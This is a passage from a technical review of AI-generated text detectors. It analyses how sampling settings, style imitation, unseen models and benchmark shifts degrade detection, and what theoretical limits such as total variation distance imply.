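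Fröhling and Zubiaga suspected that such a detector learns a separate sub-detector for each source rather than anything that machine texts have in common. If so, it would make sense to build the sub-detectors deliberately and combine their outputs. They did not test that design across settings, but they combined two kinds of detector. Their features had done better on untruncated text, while a classifier based on weighted word counts had done better with k = 40. A small neural network that took both detectors' scores beat each of them on all six sources, with an accuracy of 0.918 on untruncated text from small GPT-2 and 0.971 on truncated text. But they trained and tested each combination on a single source, so its success is little evidence of how it would perform in a setting it has not seen.

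Later work had better results with mixed training, at least for other kinds of detector. Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned the neural model RoBERTa on Llama-3.2-3B texts from one group of settings at a time. When trained on temperatures below 1, it was 63% accurate on temperatures above 1, and the reverse gave 52%. When trained on a mixture of all the settings, it was at least 95% accurate on every one. This contradicts the idea that no single classifier can work across different sampling methods.

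The gain depended on testing with familiar human texts. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the BBC articles in the test set with news from another collection, average accuracy fell to 72%. They suspect that the detector had overfitted to the human texts in its training data.

A much simpler classifier also worked well on mixed settings. When Garcés Arias and colleagues pooled 53 settings for each model, their two features gave an average AUROC of 0.950, slightly below the 0.974 of classifiers trained for each setting separately. A classifier trained only on the largest GPT-2 scored 0.949 on five newer open models. These results are good evidence that different models leave similar traces when they sample in similar ways, but weaker evidence about unrestricted sampling, because the software's default settings could have truncated sampling further than the stated setting did. The pool may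 therefore contain little text sampled without truncation, the kind on which Fröhling and Zubiaga's detectors failed.

### Repetition penalties

A repetition penalty directly increases vocabulary variety. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to measure its effect on detectors systematically. Its benchmark covers 11 models and eight text types. The models generated text either by always choosing the most likely token or by sampling from the full distribution, and the open models used each method with and without a repetition penalty. The study tested 12 detectors, with each threshold set to flag 5% of the human texts.

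The repetition penalty reduced the share of machine texts that detectors caught by up to 38 percentage points. Detectors did better when the model always took the likeliest token than when it sampled. The eight open detectors were neural or likelihood-based, so the results do not apply directly to hand-designed features. However, such features include measures of the repetition that the penalty removes.

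The worst failures were almost total. The table shows the best and worst results of four detectors on news articles.

| Detector | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 100% (GPT-4, likeliest token) | 0.1% (Mistral, sampling with penalty) |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% (GPT-4, likeliest token) | 0% (MPT, sampling with penalty) |
| Originality | 100% (ChatGPT, sampling) | 14% (MPT, likeliest token with penalty) |
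| RADAR | 100% (GPT-2, likeliest token) | 40.3% (Mistral, sampling with penalty) |

The model changes along with the setting in every row, so the poor detection cannot be attributed to the penalty alone. Still, Binoculars caught only 0.1% of machine texts at a threshold that flags 5% of human texts. Random guessing would catch about 5%, which suggests that Binoculars was rating the machine texts as less machine-like than the human ones.

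Dubois and colleagues confirmed this a year later by measuring AUROC on text from a single model, Llama-3.2-3B. Binoculars scored 0.993 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.945 at 0.9 and 0.020 at 1.1. Its score therefore fell below chance (0.5) somewhere between the last two temperatures, a range that includes 1. A repetition penalty of 1.05, the mildest they tried, lowered the score to 0.071.

Some of these failures matter less than they appear to. At a penalty of 1.20, the strength used in *RAID*, the Llama texts had an MTLD of 4,374, against 94.6 for the human texts. Dubois and colleagues describe text produced with the stronger penalties as often nonsensical, and few people would submit such text as their own work. They also note that adding a second threshold, to flag scores that look too human, would correct Binoculars' errors on text produced with the mild penalty. It would not help Fast-DetectGPT,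 because its scores for human and machine texts overlapped almost completely at that setting.

The more serious problem is text whose vocabulary is about as varied as a person's. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.636 with k = 1,000 and 0.767 at the setting that came closest to the human texts on MTLD. Both scores are too low to support an accusation, and reversing the verdicts would not help because both are above 0.5.

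Modest changes in settings also affect how well detectors work on text from other models. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) compares several likelihood-based detectors at common settings. The simplest, which averages the log-probability of the words, scored 0.68 on news text from OPT-2.7B with k = 40 and 0.94 at a temperature of 0.7. A stronger detector, Lastde++, scored 0.93 on OPT-2.7B with top-p at 0.96 and 0.97 at a temperature of 0.7. On stories from GPT-5-chat, the same two settings gave 0.45 and 0.57. The choice of setting moved the GPT-5-chat score from one side of 0.5 to the other, but the change of model lowered the scores far more.

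### Text in one person's style

A generator can also produce reversed features without any change to its sampling. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven likelihood-based detectors on machine text that imitated particular people. For the literary part of their benchmark, they further trained three models on the works of seven authors, including Jane Austen, Plato and Mark Twain. Each model was then given the first 30 tokens of a passage and continued it. For the blog part, four larger models imitated bloggers after seeing one to three of each blogger's other posts.

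Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.990 on ordinary ChatGPT text and 0.087 on literary imitations by Qwen3-4B. A detector based on entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word, had an AUROC of 0.26 on the ChatGPT text and 0.76 on the imitations. It treats high uncertainty as a sign of machine-written text, which was wrong for ChatGPT but right for the imitations. Across all detectors, models and authors, 93 of the 147 literary tests (63%) gave an AUROC below 0.5, compared with 25 of 140 tests (18%) on general text.

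Gao and colleagues call this the feature-inversion trap. To find out which property was reversing, they represented each text as a vector taken from inside GPT-2. For ordinary writing they computed the difference between a machine text and a human text, v, and for literary writing they computed the corresponding difference, u. They then searched for the direction w, of length 1, that makes this sum as small as possible:

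R(w) = Σ (w·v)(w·u)

A product is negative when the gap between machine and human text has opposite signs in ordinary and literary writing. The reversal is therefore strongest along the direction with the lowest sum.

A search of this kind will nearly always find some direction that reverses, but two results suggest that detectors depend on this one. Across 45 subsets of the data, the rank correlation between the gap along this direction and AUROC was stronger than 0.77 in absolute value for six of the seven detectors. Gao and colleagues also shuffled the tokens of texts until the texts were meaningless, then sorted them by their position along the direction. The detectors still tended to separate the two ends, but they did little better than chance when the texts were sorted along an unrelated direction.

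Lexical diversity appears to be part of what reverses. Gao and colleagues estimated it roughly by measuring how widely the vectors for a text's words spread out. Human texts scored 10.0 and machine texts 6.6 in ordinary writing, but 12.0 and 13.1 in a sample of Austen and imitations of her.

Imitation may not be the only cause. The literary imitations came from base models, without instruction tuning, at a temperature of 1, while the ordinary texts came from ChatGPT and three other models. The measurements on Llama-3.2-3B show that a base model at that temperature can exceed human variety without imitating anyone. The blog results also suggest that the effect is less general. The average AUROC fell below 0.5 only for GPT-4o, at 0.40, and was 0.84 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.69 for each of two Claude models.

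Detectors that learn from labelled examples failed differently. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on general text, and its AUROC fell from 0.999 on that text to 0.53 on the literary imitations and 0.65 on the blogs, which is close to guessing but not a reversal. When trained on the literary imitations instead, it scored above 0.999 on them but only 0.68 on the blogs and 0.71 on general text. Training on both general and literary text restored near-perfect scores on those two, but the score on the blogs, still absent from the training data, rose only to 0.72.

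## Tests on generators and text types absent from training

People who check a text rarely know which model wrote it, and the model may be newer than the detector. Researchers simulate this with leave-one-out tests. They train a detector on every source but one, test it on the source they left out, and repeat until each source has been left out once.

If researchers leave a model family, such as Meta's LLaMA models, out of the training data, the generator is new but the human test texts still come from familiar sources. If they leave out a text type, such as customer reviews, both the human and the machine test texts are of an unfamiliar type, although the training data still includes other texts by the same models. They can also leave out a family and a text type together.

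One team usually builds the whole collection with the same prompts and formatting, so the detector can use traces of that process on the held-out part too. Testing on another team's collection removes this help, but it changes the generators, text types, prompts and formatting at once, so a fall in the score is hard to explain.

### From one benchmark to another

Pudasaini and colleagues tested their detectors on another team's data. They used two benchmarks from separate 2025 contests. PAN contains essays, news and fiction, and their best detector scored 97.34 on it. COLING is larger and includes texts from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and WikiHow. They chose 30 features separately for each benchmark and trained four kinds of classifier. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The last row shows roughly what a program would score by calling every text machine-written.

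| Classifier | PAN to PAN | PAN to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |
| Flag everything | 78 | 77 | 77 | 78 |

XGBoost, a decision-tree method like LightGBM, fell from 96.94 to 67.23. None of the PAN-trained classifiers did better on COLING than a program that flags every text.

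Classifiers trained on COLING and tested on PAN scored higher than those trained on PAN and tested on COLING. But three of the four COLING-trained classifiers scored within two points of a baseline that flags every text as AI-generated, and they had done little better on COLING itself. In a test on 10,000 COLING texts, the random forest wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human ones (74%). Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's greater variety may produce detectors that generalise better, but these results give that idea little support.

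That false positive rate matters for the next test, which used texts from three models newer than both benchmarks. The table shows the share of machine texts that each detector missed.

| Generator | Texts | Support vector machine trained on PAN | Random forest trained on COLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.25% | 3.42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.76% | 3.51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.43% | 18.40% |

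The two detectors had trouble with different models, so how hard a model was to detect depended on the detector. The random forest's low miss rates are weak evidence that it can tell AI text from human text. It flagged about 82% of the Gemini 3 Pro texts, but it had also flagged 74% of the human texts on COLING. The new test contained no human texts, so it can't be used to calculate a false positive rate for either detector.

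To find out why transfer failed, Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP to measure how much each feature contributed to the detectors' verdicts. The variety of parts of speech mattered most on PAN, while the number of paragraphs and how far a standard program could compress the text mattered most on COLING. Human texts that the COLING detector correctly cleared had a median of 17 paragraphs, but those it wrongly flagged had a median of one, the same as the machine texts it caught. They conclude that the detectors had learned to recognise the collections rather than machine authorship.

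The paragraph counts support that conclusion, but the part-of-speech feature seems to be on different scales in the two benchmarks. Pudasaini and colleagues define it as the entropy of the part-of-speech tags, which measures how evenly a text uses them. It averages about 2 in PAN and 12 in COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would require around 4,000 different tags, and English tag sets have a few dozen. A detector that relied on this feature would therefore fail after the switch between benchmarks, whatever the texts were like.

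The features did sometimes transfer. Pudasaini and colleagues combined the four classifiers and tested them on Ghostbuster, a third collection not used for training. When trained on PAN, the combination had an average F1 of 94.6, compared with 64.0 for the support vector machine alone. When trained on COLING, it scored 87.1, compared with 78.6 for the random forest alone. Combining classifiers should not have helped this much if the features carried only information about the training collection.

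### A good ranking with a bad threshold

A detector can fail on new text in two ways. In a ranking failure, human texts score as high as machine texts or higher, so no threshold separates them well. In a threshold failure, machine texts still tend to score higher, but the old threshold is in the wrong place. AUROC falls only with ranking failure, whereas accuracy and F1 fall with both.

The difference matters for interpreting the largest leave-one-out study of stylometric features, *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026). The study extended MAGE, a 2024 benchmark, to 30 models in seven families, with ten text types. Each model received the first 30 words of a human text and continued it. The detector was a linear support vector machine, which computes a weighted sum of features like the one in the *Federalist*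 study. Its 284 features included measures of grammar, vocabulary, emotion and readability.

| Test | Macro F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar family, one detector for each | 0.741 | 0.985 |
| Family held out | 0.624 | 0.957 |
| Familiar text type, one detector for each | 0.903 | 0.986 |
| Text type held out | 0.800 | 0.964 |
| Family and text type both held out | 0.602 | 0.951 |
| Four new text types, GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.811 | 0.883 |

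Testing on a new model family lowers macro F1 sharply but hardly changes AUROC. Of the four tests on unfamiliar text, the one in the last row has the best macro F1 and the worst AUROC.

Much of this disagreement comes from unequal numbers of human and machine texts in a test (class imbalance). With a family and a text type both held out, accuracy was 0.689 and average recall was 0.808. Average recall is the mean of the share of human texts classified correctly and the share of machine texts classified correctly, so it would equal accuracy if the test had as many human texts as machine ones. MAGE has similar numbers of each overall, but a test on one family uses only that family's machine texts. If the test uses all the human texts of the held-out type, it has about 650 human texts for every 100 machine ones.

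With those proportions, the two averages imply that the detector caught roughly 97% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 35% of the human ones. Out of 750 texts, it would flag 97 machine texts and about 230 human ones, giving a macro F1 of 0.62, close to the 0.602 that El Attar and colleagues report. The same error rates would give 0.80 with 650 texts of each kind.

The threshold was also misplaced, since the detector made far more errors on human texts than on machine texts. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.951 can reach an average recall of about 0.88 at the best threshold, but this one reached only 0.808. The misplaced threshold therefore explains part of the gap between 0.951 and 0.602, but the imbalance explains more.

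The same arithmetic explains nearly all the differences between model families. The last column below shows the macro F1 of a hypothetical detector that catches 97% of every family's texts and flags 33% of the human texts. It assumes that each of the 30 models supplied the same number of test texts.

| Held-out family | Models | Reported macro F1 | Macro F1 with fixed error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
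| EleutherAI | 2 | 0.527 | 0.55 |
| GLM | 2 | 0.562 | 0.55 |
| BigScience | 3 | 0.594 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0.610 | 0.59 |
| FLAN-T5 | 5 | 0.670 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA | 6 | 0.692 | 0.68 |
| OPT | 9 | 0.715 | 0.72 |

The reported scores rise with the number of models in the family, which would happen even if every family were equally easy to detect. So they are poor evidence that EleutherAI's models are harder to detect than OPT's, or that new families escape detection at all. The bigger problem is false positives on human texts from familiar sources.

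Imbalance also matters outside the benchmark. If 100 of 750 essays were machine-written, a detector with these error rates would catch nearly all 100, but people would have written about 70% of the essays it flagged.

A threshold failure is easier to repair than a ranking failure. Anyone with enough human texts of the new type can raise the threshold until few of them are flagged, without needing any text from the new generator. But the resulting detector may not be useful, even if its AUROC is high. In *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, David (2026) found that Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.93 on academic texts by GPT-4.1, but caught none of the machine texts when the threshold was set to flag 1% of human texts. Most machine texts scored higher than most human texts, but the highest-scoring human texts scored higher than every machine text. El Attar and colleagues do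 not report detection rates at a low false positive rate, so their AUROC of 0.951 does not show whether a university could use the detector.

Their final test, on new text types and two OpenAI models absent from training, had nearly equal numbers of human and machine texts, so class imbalance did not lower its macro F1 of 0.811. However, this average combines very different results. The table gives macro F1 with AUROC in brackets.

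| New text type | GPT-4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.979 (0.999) | 0.993 (1.000) |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.905 (0.985) | 0.815 (0.874) |
| PubMed scientific texts | 0.885 (0.984) | 0.806 (0.874) |
| DialogSum conversations | 0.488 (0.828) | 0.443 (0.758) |

Except on news articles, the newer model's text was harder to detect, and the AUROC scores show that this was partly because the detector was worse at ranking AI text above human text. The type of text made more difference than the model. The detector was almost perfect on news and almost useless on conversations, so no single accuracy figure describes its performance on "new text".

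### The dispute over vocabulary richness

El Attar and colleagues argue that most of their features depend on the model or text type but that one small group carries over reliably. They call it lexical richness, and it consists of three measurements:

- the type-token ratio
- the number of words in a text that occur nowhere else in the training or test set to which it belongs
- the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs

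Removing these three from the 284 features lowered macro F1 from 0.832 to 0.689 on familiar data and from 0.811 to 0.575 on the new text types with GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also lowered the score for every held-out family and every held-out text type. A detector with only these three features scored 0.894 on the new text types, higher than the detector with all 284. Evidently, the other 281 features had led the detector to learn patterns in the training data that did not hold elsewhere.

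Shan and colleagues point to some precedent for this in research on automated essay scoring, where surface features such as vocabulary richness carried over well from one essay question to another.

Pudasaini and colleagues' averages do not seem to show a consistent difference in type-token ratio between human and AI text. The difference reverses direction between the PAN and COLING datasets, and there is none on Ghostbuster.

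| Benchmark | Ratio, human | Ratio, machine | Mean words, human | Mean words, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN | 0.555 | 0.590 | 695 | 575 |
| COLING | 0.626 | 0.608 | 260 | 238 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.494 | 0.494 | 587 | 476 |

The text lengths suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. A type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words keep coming back, and the human texts are longer in all three benchmarks. Dubois and colleagues' growth exponent for human texts, 0.595, gives a rough correction. If the number of distinct words grows as length to the power 0.595, the ratio shrinks as length to the power −0.405. Cutting the human texts in PAN to the length of the machine texts would then raise their ratio to

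0.555 × (695/575)^0.405 ≈ 0.60,

which is above the machine texts' 0.590. The same correction gives human ratios of 0.65 on COLING and 0.54 on Ghostbuster, so human writing would have the more varied vocabulary in all three. This is only a crude estimate, since lengths vary a great deal within each benchmark. Still, the reversal between PAN and COLING may have more to do with length than with style.

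Text length is an even bigger concern for El Attar and colleagues' own result. To illustrate lexical richness, they print pairs of news texts with the same opening. In one pair, the human article has 978 tokens and a ratio of 0.276, while LLaMA's version has 160 tokens and a ratio of 0.675. In another, the human article has 1,191 tokens and a ratio of 0.292, while an OpenAI model's version has 190 tokens and a ratio of 0.558. The rough correction raises the human ratios to 0.57, still below LLaMA's, and 0.61, now above the OpenAI model's.

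If models usually stop well before the human author did, a high type-token ratio will indicate machine authorship across many families and text types, just as a robust marker of style would. Removing lexical richness lowered macro F1 most on held-out XSum, the news collection that these pairs come from, where it fell by 0.278. El Attar and colleagues also removed the six surface features, which include the number of tokens, and the score on the new text types improved slightly. This does not rule out a length effect, because the type-token ratio still depends on length. A better test would be to cut the human and machine texts to the same number of words and measure them again.

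The second measurement depends on which other texts are in the set, because it uses words that occur in only one text. The same essay will have fewer such words in a set of 60,000 texts than in a set of 600, so the measurement can change with the size of the test set even if nobody's style has changed. A teacher with a single essay could not compute a comparable value.

The two studies also used very different texts. Every machine text in El Attar and colleagues' main experiments continues a human opening, and most of the 30 models are older, including versions of OPT and FLAN-T5 with fewer than a billion parameters. In PAN, some human writers were told to disguise their style, and contest participants had disguised some of the machine texts. The vocabulary gap therefore need not be the same size in both collections, or even have the same sign.

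The usefulness of lexical richness also varied by family. In detectors trained and tested on a single family, removing it lowered macro F1 by 0.095 for FLAN-T5 but raised it by 0.003 for OpenAI and 0.016 for GLM. Because El Attar and colleagues report only macro F1 for these removals, a large drop could mean that the detector ranked texts less accurately or only that its threshold shifted. Their result is good evidence that three measurements can transfer within collections built like theirs, but it does not establish that machine text has a characteristic vocabulary richness when texts are equally long.

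### Which features track success on new text

In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) examined whether detectors do worse when particular linguistic features change. They had seven models write abstracts, news, reviews and answers to questions with six kinds of prompt. They asked for texts about as long as the human ones and removed headings, lists and phrases such as "Certainly!". They then fine-tuned two neural models, XLM-RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on one combination at a time and tested them on others.

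The detectors were nearly perfect on data like their training data. Accuracy fell most when the text type changed, averaging as low as 57% for detectors trained on abstracts and tested on news. It also fell, to 80–89%, when the prompt included three human-written examples to imitate and the detector had trained on other prompts.

For each of 80 features, Xia and colleagues calculated how much the gap between human and machine text had changed:

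shift = (human − machine in training) − (human − machine in the test)

They then correlated the shift in each of the 80 features with detector accuracy. For transfer between models, the strongest correlation was with past-tense verbs for the DeBERTa detectors, at 0.42, and with the pronoun "it" for the RoBERTa detectors, at 0.39. A correlation of 0.42 accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. For transfer between text types, where the losses were greatest, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of features tested.

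This method can miss features that matter. The shift in a feature from news to reviews has the opposite sign to the shift from reviews to news. If accuracy falls equally in both directions, the correlation is close to zero even if the change in the feature caused both falls. Finding no significant features for text types is therefore weak evidence that no single feature is responsible.

Using rank correlation, Xia and colleagues found that one of the three features most strongly associated with DeBERTa's transfer between models was the type-token ratio, a measure of vocabulary variety. They averaged it over a sliding window, which largely removes the effect of text length, so variety seems to matter for detection even in texts of similar length. But the correlation exists only because the gap in variety differs from one generator to another, which is hard to reconcile with a marker that all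 machine text shares.

### Whether neural detectors transfer better

In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) compared several kinds of detector on two question-and-answer collections, HC3 and ELI5, matching each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its length. ChatGPT wrote the machine answers in HC3, and Mistral-7B wrote those in ELI5. About 69% of the HC3 questions came from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so moving between the collections changes the generator more than the text type. The table gives AUROC.

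| Detector | HC3 to HC3 | HC3 to ELI5 | ELI5 to ELI5 | ELI5 to HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 22 features | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.962 | 0.634 |
| XGBoost, over 60 features | 1.000 | 0.863 | 0.997 | 0.904 |
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.994 | 0.908 |
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.953 | 0.889 |

On data like its training data, XGBoost matched the best neural detectors. On the other collection, it did clearly worse than RoBERTa and about as well as DeBERTa-v3. Its features included how predictable each sentence was under GPT-2, so they were not purely stylometric. The forest with 22 simpler features did much worse, but it was also a different kind of classifier, so XGBoost's extra features may not explain the whole difference.

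Neural detectors can have threshold failures too. DeBERTa-v3, trained on HC3, had an AUROC of 0.876 on ELI5 but an accuracy of only 0.573, because it flagged about 85% of the human texts. XGBoost had an accuracy of 0.725, and its average scores suggest that it made the opposite error, missing about half of the machine texts while flagging few human ones.

Baidya and colleagues also tested detectors trained on HC3 on five open models' answers to HC3 and ELI5 questions, using 200 answers per model from each collection. They report these results only for neural detectors, so the results do not show whether stylometric features handle an unseen generator better or worse. RoBERTa's AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.993 on HC3 questions. On ELI5 questions it fell to 0.858 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and DeBERTa-v3 performed at chance for some models. Similarity to ChatGPT did not make a model easier to detect.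 The two Qwen models were among the closest to ChatGPT by distances measured inside DeBERTa-v3, yet they caused some of the largest drops in performance.

The advantage of neural detectors is smaller in El Attar and colleagues' comparison. On the new text types with GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the fine-tuned neural model Longformer had a macro F1 of 0.703, against 0.811 for the 284 features. Longformer's AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.892 against 0.883, so it ranked the texts at least as well, and its lower F1 came from its classification threshold.

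A neural detector held to a low false positive rate can fail when only the generator changes. David fine-tuned RoBERTa on text from one OpenAI model at a time and measured how many AI-generated texts it caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Tested on | Trained on GPT-3.5 | Trained on o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 97% | 56% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 92% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 57% | 96% |
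| o4-mini (2025) | 22% | 98% |

Two years of ordinary model development reduced detection from 97% to 22%. Training a detector on the newest model improved detection of other models from the same period, but not of the oldest one. In Anthropic's Claude family, a detector trained on the newest of four models caught only 48% of the oldest model's texts.

### Training on more generators

Training on as many generators as possible, the obvious remedy, can make a detector worse. In an experiment reported in their appendix, El Attar and colleagues trained detectors on models' continuations of posts from a Reddit debating forum, then tested them on models' replies to posts from the same forum. A detector trained only on OpenAI and LLaMA models caught 90% of the replies by GPT and LLaMA models, despite the different prompt. A detector trained on all 30 models caught 26% of the replies by GPT, LLaMA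 and Mistral models.

Mistral was new to the detector, but it wrote only a third of the replies. The detector caught at most 39% of the GPT and LLaMA replies, a figure that assumes it missed every Mistral reply, although both families were still in its training data. A linear detector has one weight for each feature. If small, older models differ from people in one direction on a feature and recent chatbots differ in the other, a weight that suits the average of 30 models may work poorly for the chatbots.

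David saw a similar loss with a neural detector at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector caught an average of 73% of GPT-4o's texts when trained only on text from OpenAI models, and 38% when text from Anthropic's models was added to the training data. The 38% is the average of three training runs that caught 8%, 16% and 90%, so the difference may be due more to chance in training than to the added models.

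## What theory says about a generator that adapts

Nobody had tuned the generators in those tests to evade a detector. If someone does, a detector can fail for two reasons. The text may still differ greatly from human writing, but in ways that the detector does not measure, or it may be so close to human writing that no detector could tell them apart. The failure of one detector therefore does not show that every other detector would fail. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) note that the ease of evasion has nonetheless led to suggestions that detection is inherently intractable.

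### Beating one fixed detector

A linear detector scores a text only by the weighted sum of its features. In the invented example with type-token ratio and sentence-length spread, that sum was 1.71, and a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a sum of zero. The weight on spread was −1.5, so increasing the spread by 1.14 standard deviations brings the sum to zero, even if the type-token ratio stays the same.

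This is easier than imitating human writing, because only the weighted sum has to match, not every feature.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) made this argument about spam filters in *Adversarial Classification*. Their filter also added up a contribution from each feature, and they pointed out that a spammer needs to change only the features the filter measures. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) showed that changing one feature can be enough. If the effort of changing a feature is proportional to the size of the change, the easiest choice is the feature with the most weight per unit of effort.

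Suppose a detector adds two independent features, A and B, scaled so that human texts average 0 on each with a standard deviation of 1. Machine texts vary just as much but average 1.5 on both. Someone then adapts the generator so that its texts average −1.5 on A but still 1.5 on B. The table gives the AUROC of this detector and of another that subtracts A from B, assuming the features are normally distributed.

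| Detector | Original generator | Adapted generator |
|---|---|---|
| A + B | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| B − A | 0.50 | 0.93 |

After the generator adapts, the original detector does no better than guessing, even though the adapted texts are on average exactly as far from human writing as the original ones were. Changing the sign of one weight restores detection. With more features, a generator has more ways to evade the detector without getting closer to human writing. A text measured on El Attar and colleagues' 284 features could change in 283 independent directions without affecting the weighted sum.

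Decision trees and neural networks combine features in more complicated ways, but they too reduce a text to a score. Any useful detector gives low scores to most human texts, so many low-scoring texts exist. It is uncertain whether a generator can produce such texts and still do the job its user wants.

### When no detector could work

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on every detector that depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

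Suppose every text is plain, mixed or ornate. People write these kinds 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a model writes them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. A detector that flags ornate texts catches 40% of the machine texts and wrongly flags 20% of the human ones, a difference of 20 percentage points. No other rule gives a larger difference, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2.

Every detector flags some set of texts at each threshold, so the definition of TV implies that

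detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, obtain the limit on AUROC from this inequality. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. Write f for the false positive rate and t for TV. The curve cannot rise above f + t, and it cannot rise above 1, which f + t reaches when f = 1 − t. The area is therefore at most

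∫₀¹⁻ᵗ (f + t) df + t = (1 − t)²/2 + t(1 − t) + t = 1/2 + t − t²/2.

The last column of the table gives the lowest possible share of wrong verdicts when human and machine texts are equally common. It equals (1 − TV)/2, as Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?*

| TV | AUROC at most | Detection rate at most, with 1% false positives | Errors at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% | 50% |
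| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% | 5.5% |

A university can catch 90% of machine-written essays while flagging 1% of human ones only if the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human essays is at least 0.89. Even then, such a detector may not exist, because these are upper limits and the best possible detector can fall short of them. In the example with three kinds of text, the upper limit on AUROC is 0.68, but the best possible detector reaches only 0.63.

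### How far apart the texts are

The theorem holds for any two sources, but it does not show how far apart human and machine texts are. TV is very hard to measure because it depends on the probability of every possible text.

A detector's accuracy sets a minimum for TV. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, notes that if a classifier has accuracy a on equal numbers of human and machine texts, TV is at least 2a − 1. Reinhart and colleagues' classifier was typically 93–98% accurate, which implies a TV of at least 0.86–0.96 for their texts if the two groups were equal in size. The limit therefore does not prevent detection of ordinary chatbot text of that kind and length. For collections with formatting cues, the same calculation would mostly measure the formatting.

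A classifier that does no better than guessing may be a bad classifier, so its failure does not prove that TV is small.

Rivera Soto and colleagues' results show that a detector can fail on generated text that is still far from human writing. Tuning generators against Fast-DetectGPT reduced that detector's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35. A detector based on style embeddings, given 100 examples of the untuned model's text, still scored 0.96. Solving Sadasivan and colleagues' formula for TV gives a minimum of 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)), so a score of 0.96 implies a TV of at least about 0.72 between the tuned text and human writing.

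TV might still shrink as models improve. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) gave an early argument for this. At a fixed false positive rate, the share of machine texts that the best detector misses falls roughly as

exp(−n(H(P,Q) − H(P))),

where n is the number of tokens, H(P) measures how unpredictable human text is in itself, and H(P,Q) measures how unpredictable it is to the model. A model that predicts human text better has a smaller gap between the two, so its output is harder to detect.

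That argument applies to a model trained only to predict text and sampled without truncation. Instruction tuning optimizes for other goals, and it moved Llama 3 away from human style in Reinhart and colleagues' tests. So better models are not necessarily harder to detect, although a developer could deliberately tune one to evade detection.

TV also depends on whose writing the detector is used on. Schnell points out that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language produce different distributions of text. Garland works out the consequence for a university that does not know how each student writes. Suppose that for 10% of students, the TV between their writing and the machine's is at most 0.05. Any detector that catches 80% of machine texts must then wrongly flag at least 75% of those students' essays, which amounts to at least 7.5%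 of all human essays even if it never flags anyone else.

If the university instead insists on a false positive rate of no more than 1% for every student, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine texts. Garland chose these numbers as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. A TV of 0.05 is a demanding condition, since even a detector that knows both sources perfectly could barely tell one student's essays from the machine's.

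A detector that can compare an essay with the same student's earlier work has, on average, at least as much evidence available as one that compares it with student writing in general. This is because the total variation distance between machine text and the pooled writing of many people is never larger than the average distance between machine text and each person's writing.

### Many texts from one source

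Chakraborty and colleagues accept the limit for a single text but argue that it is too pessimistic when a detector can examine many texts from the same source. A tendency too slight to detect in one post can become obvious when averaged over hundreds. They prove that if TV is above zero, a detector given enough independent texts can be as accurate as desired. The number required grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV roughly quadruples it.

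Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width and machine texts score only 0.2 standard deviations higher than human ones. Averaging n independent texts leaves the gap unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √n, which gives

AUROC = Φ(0.2√n / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Texts averaged | Gap in standard deviations of the average | AUROC | Detection rate with 1% false positives |
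|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 2% |
| 50 | 1.41 | 0.84 | 18% |
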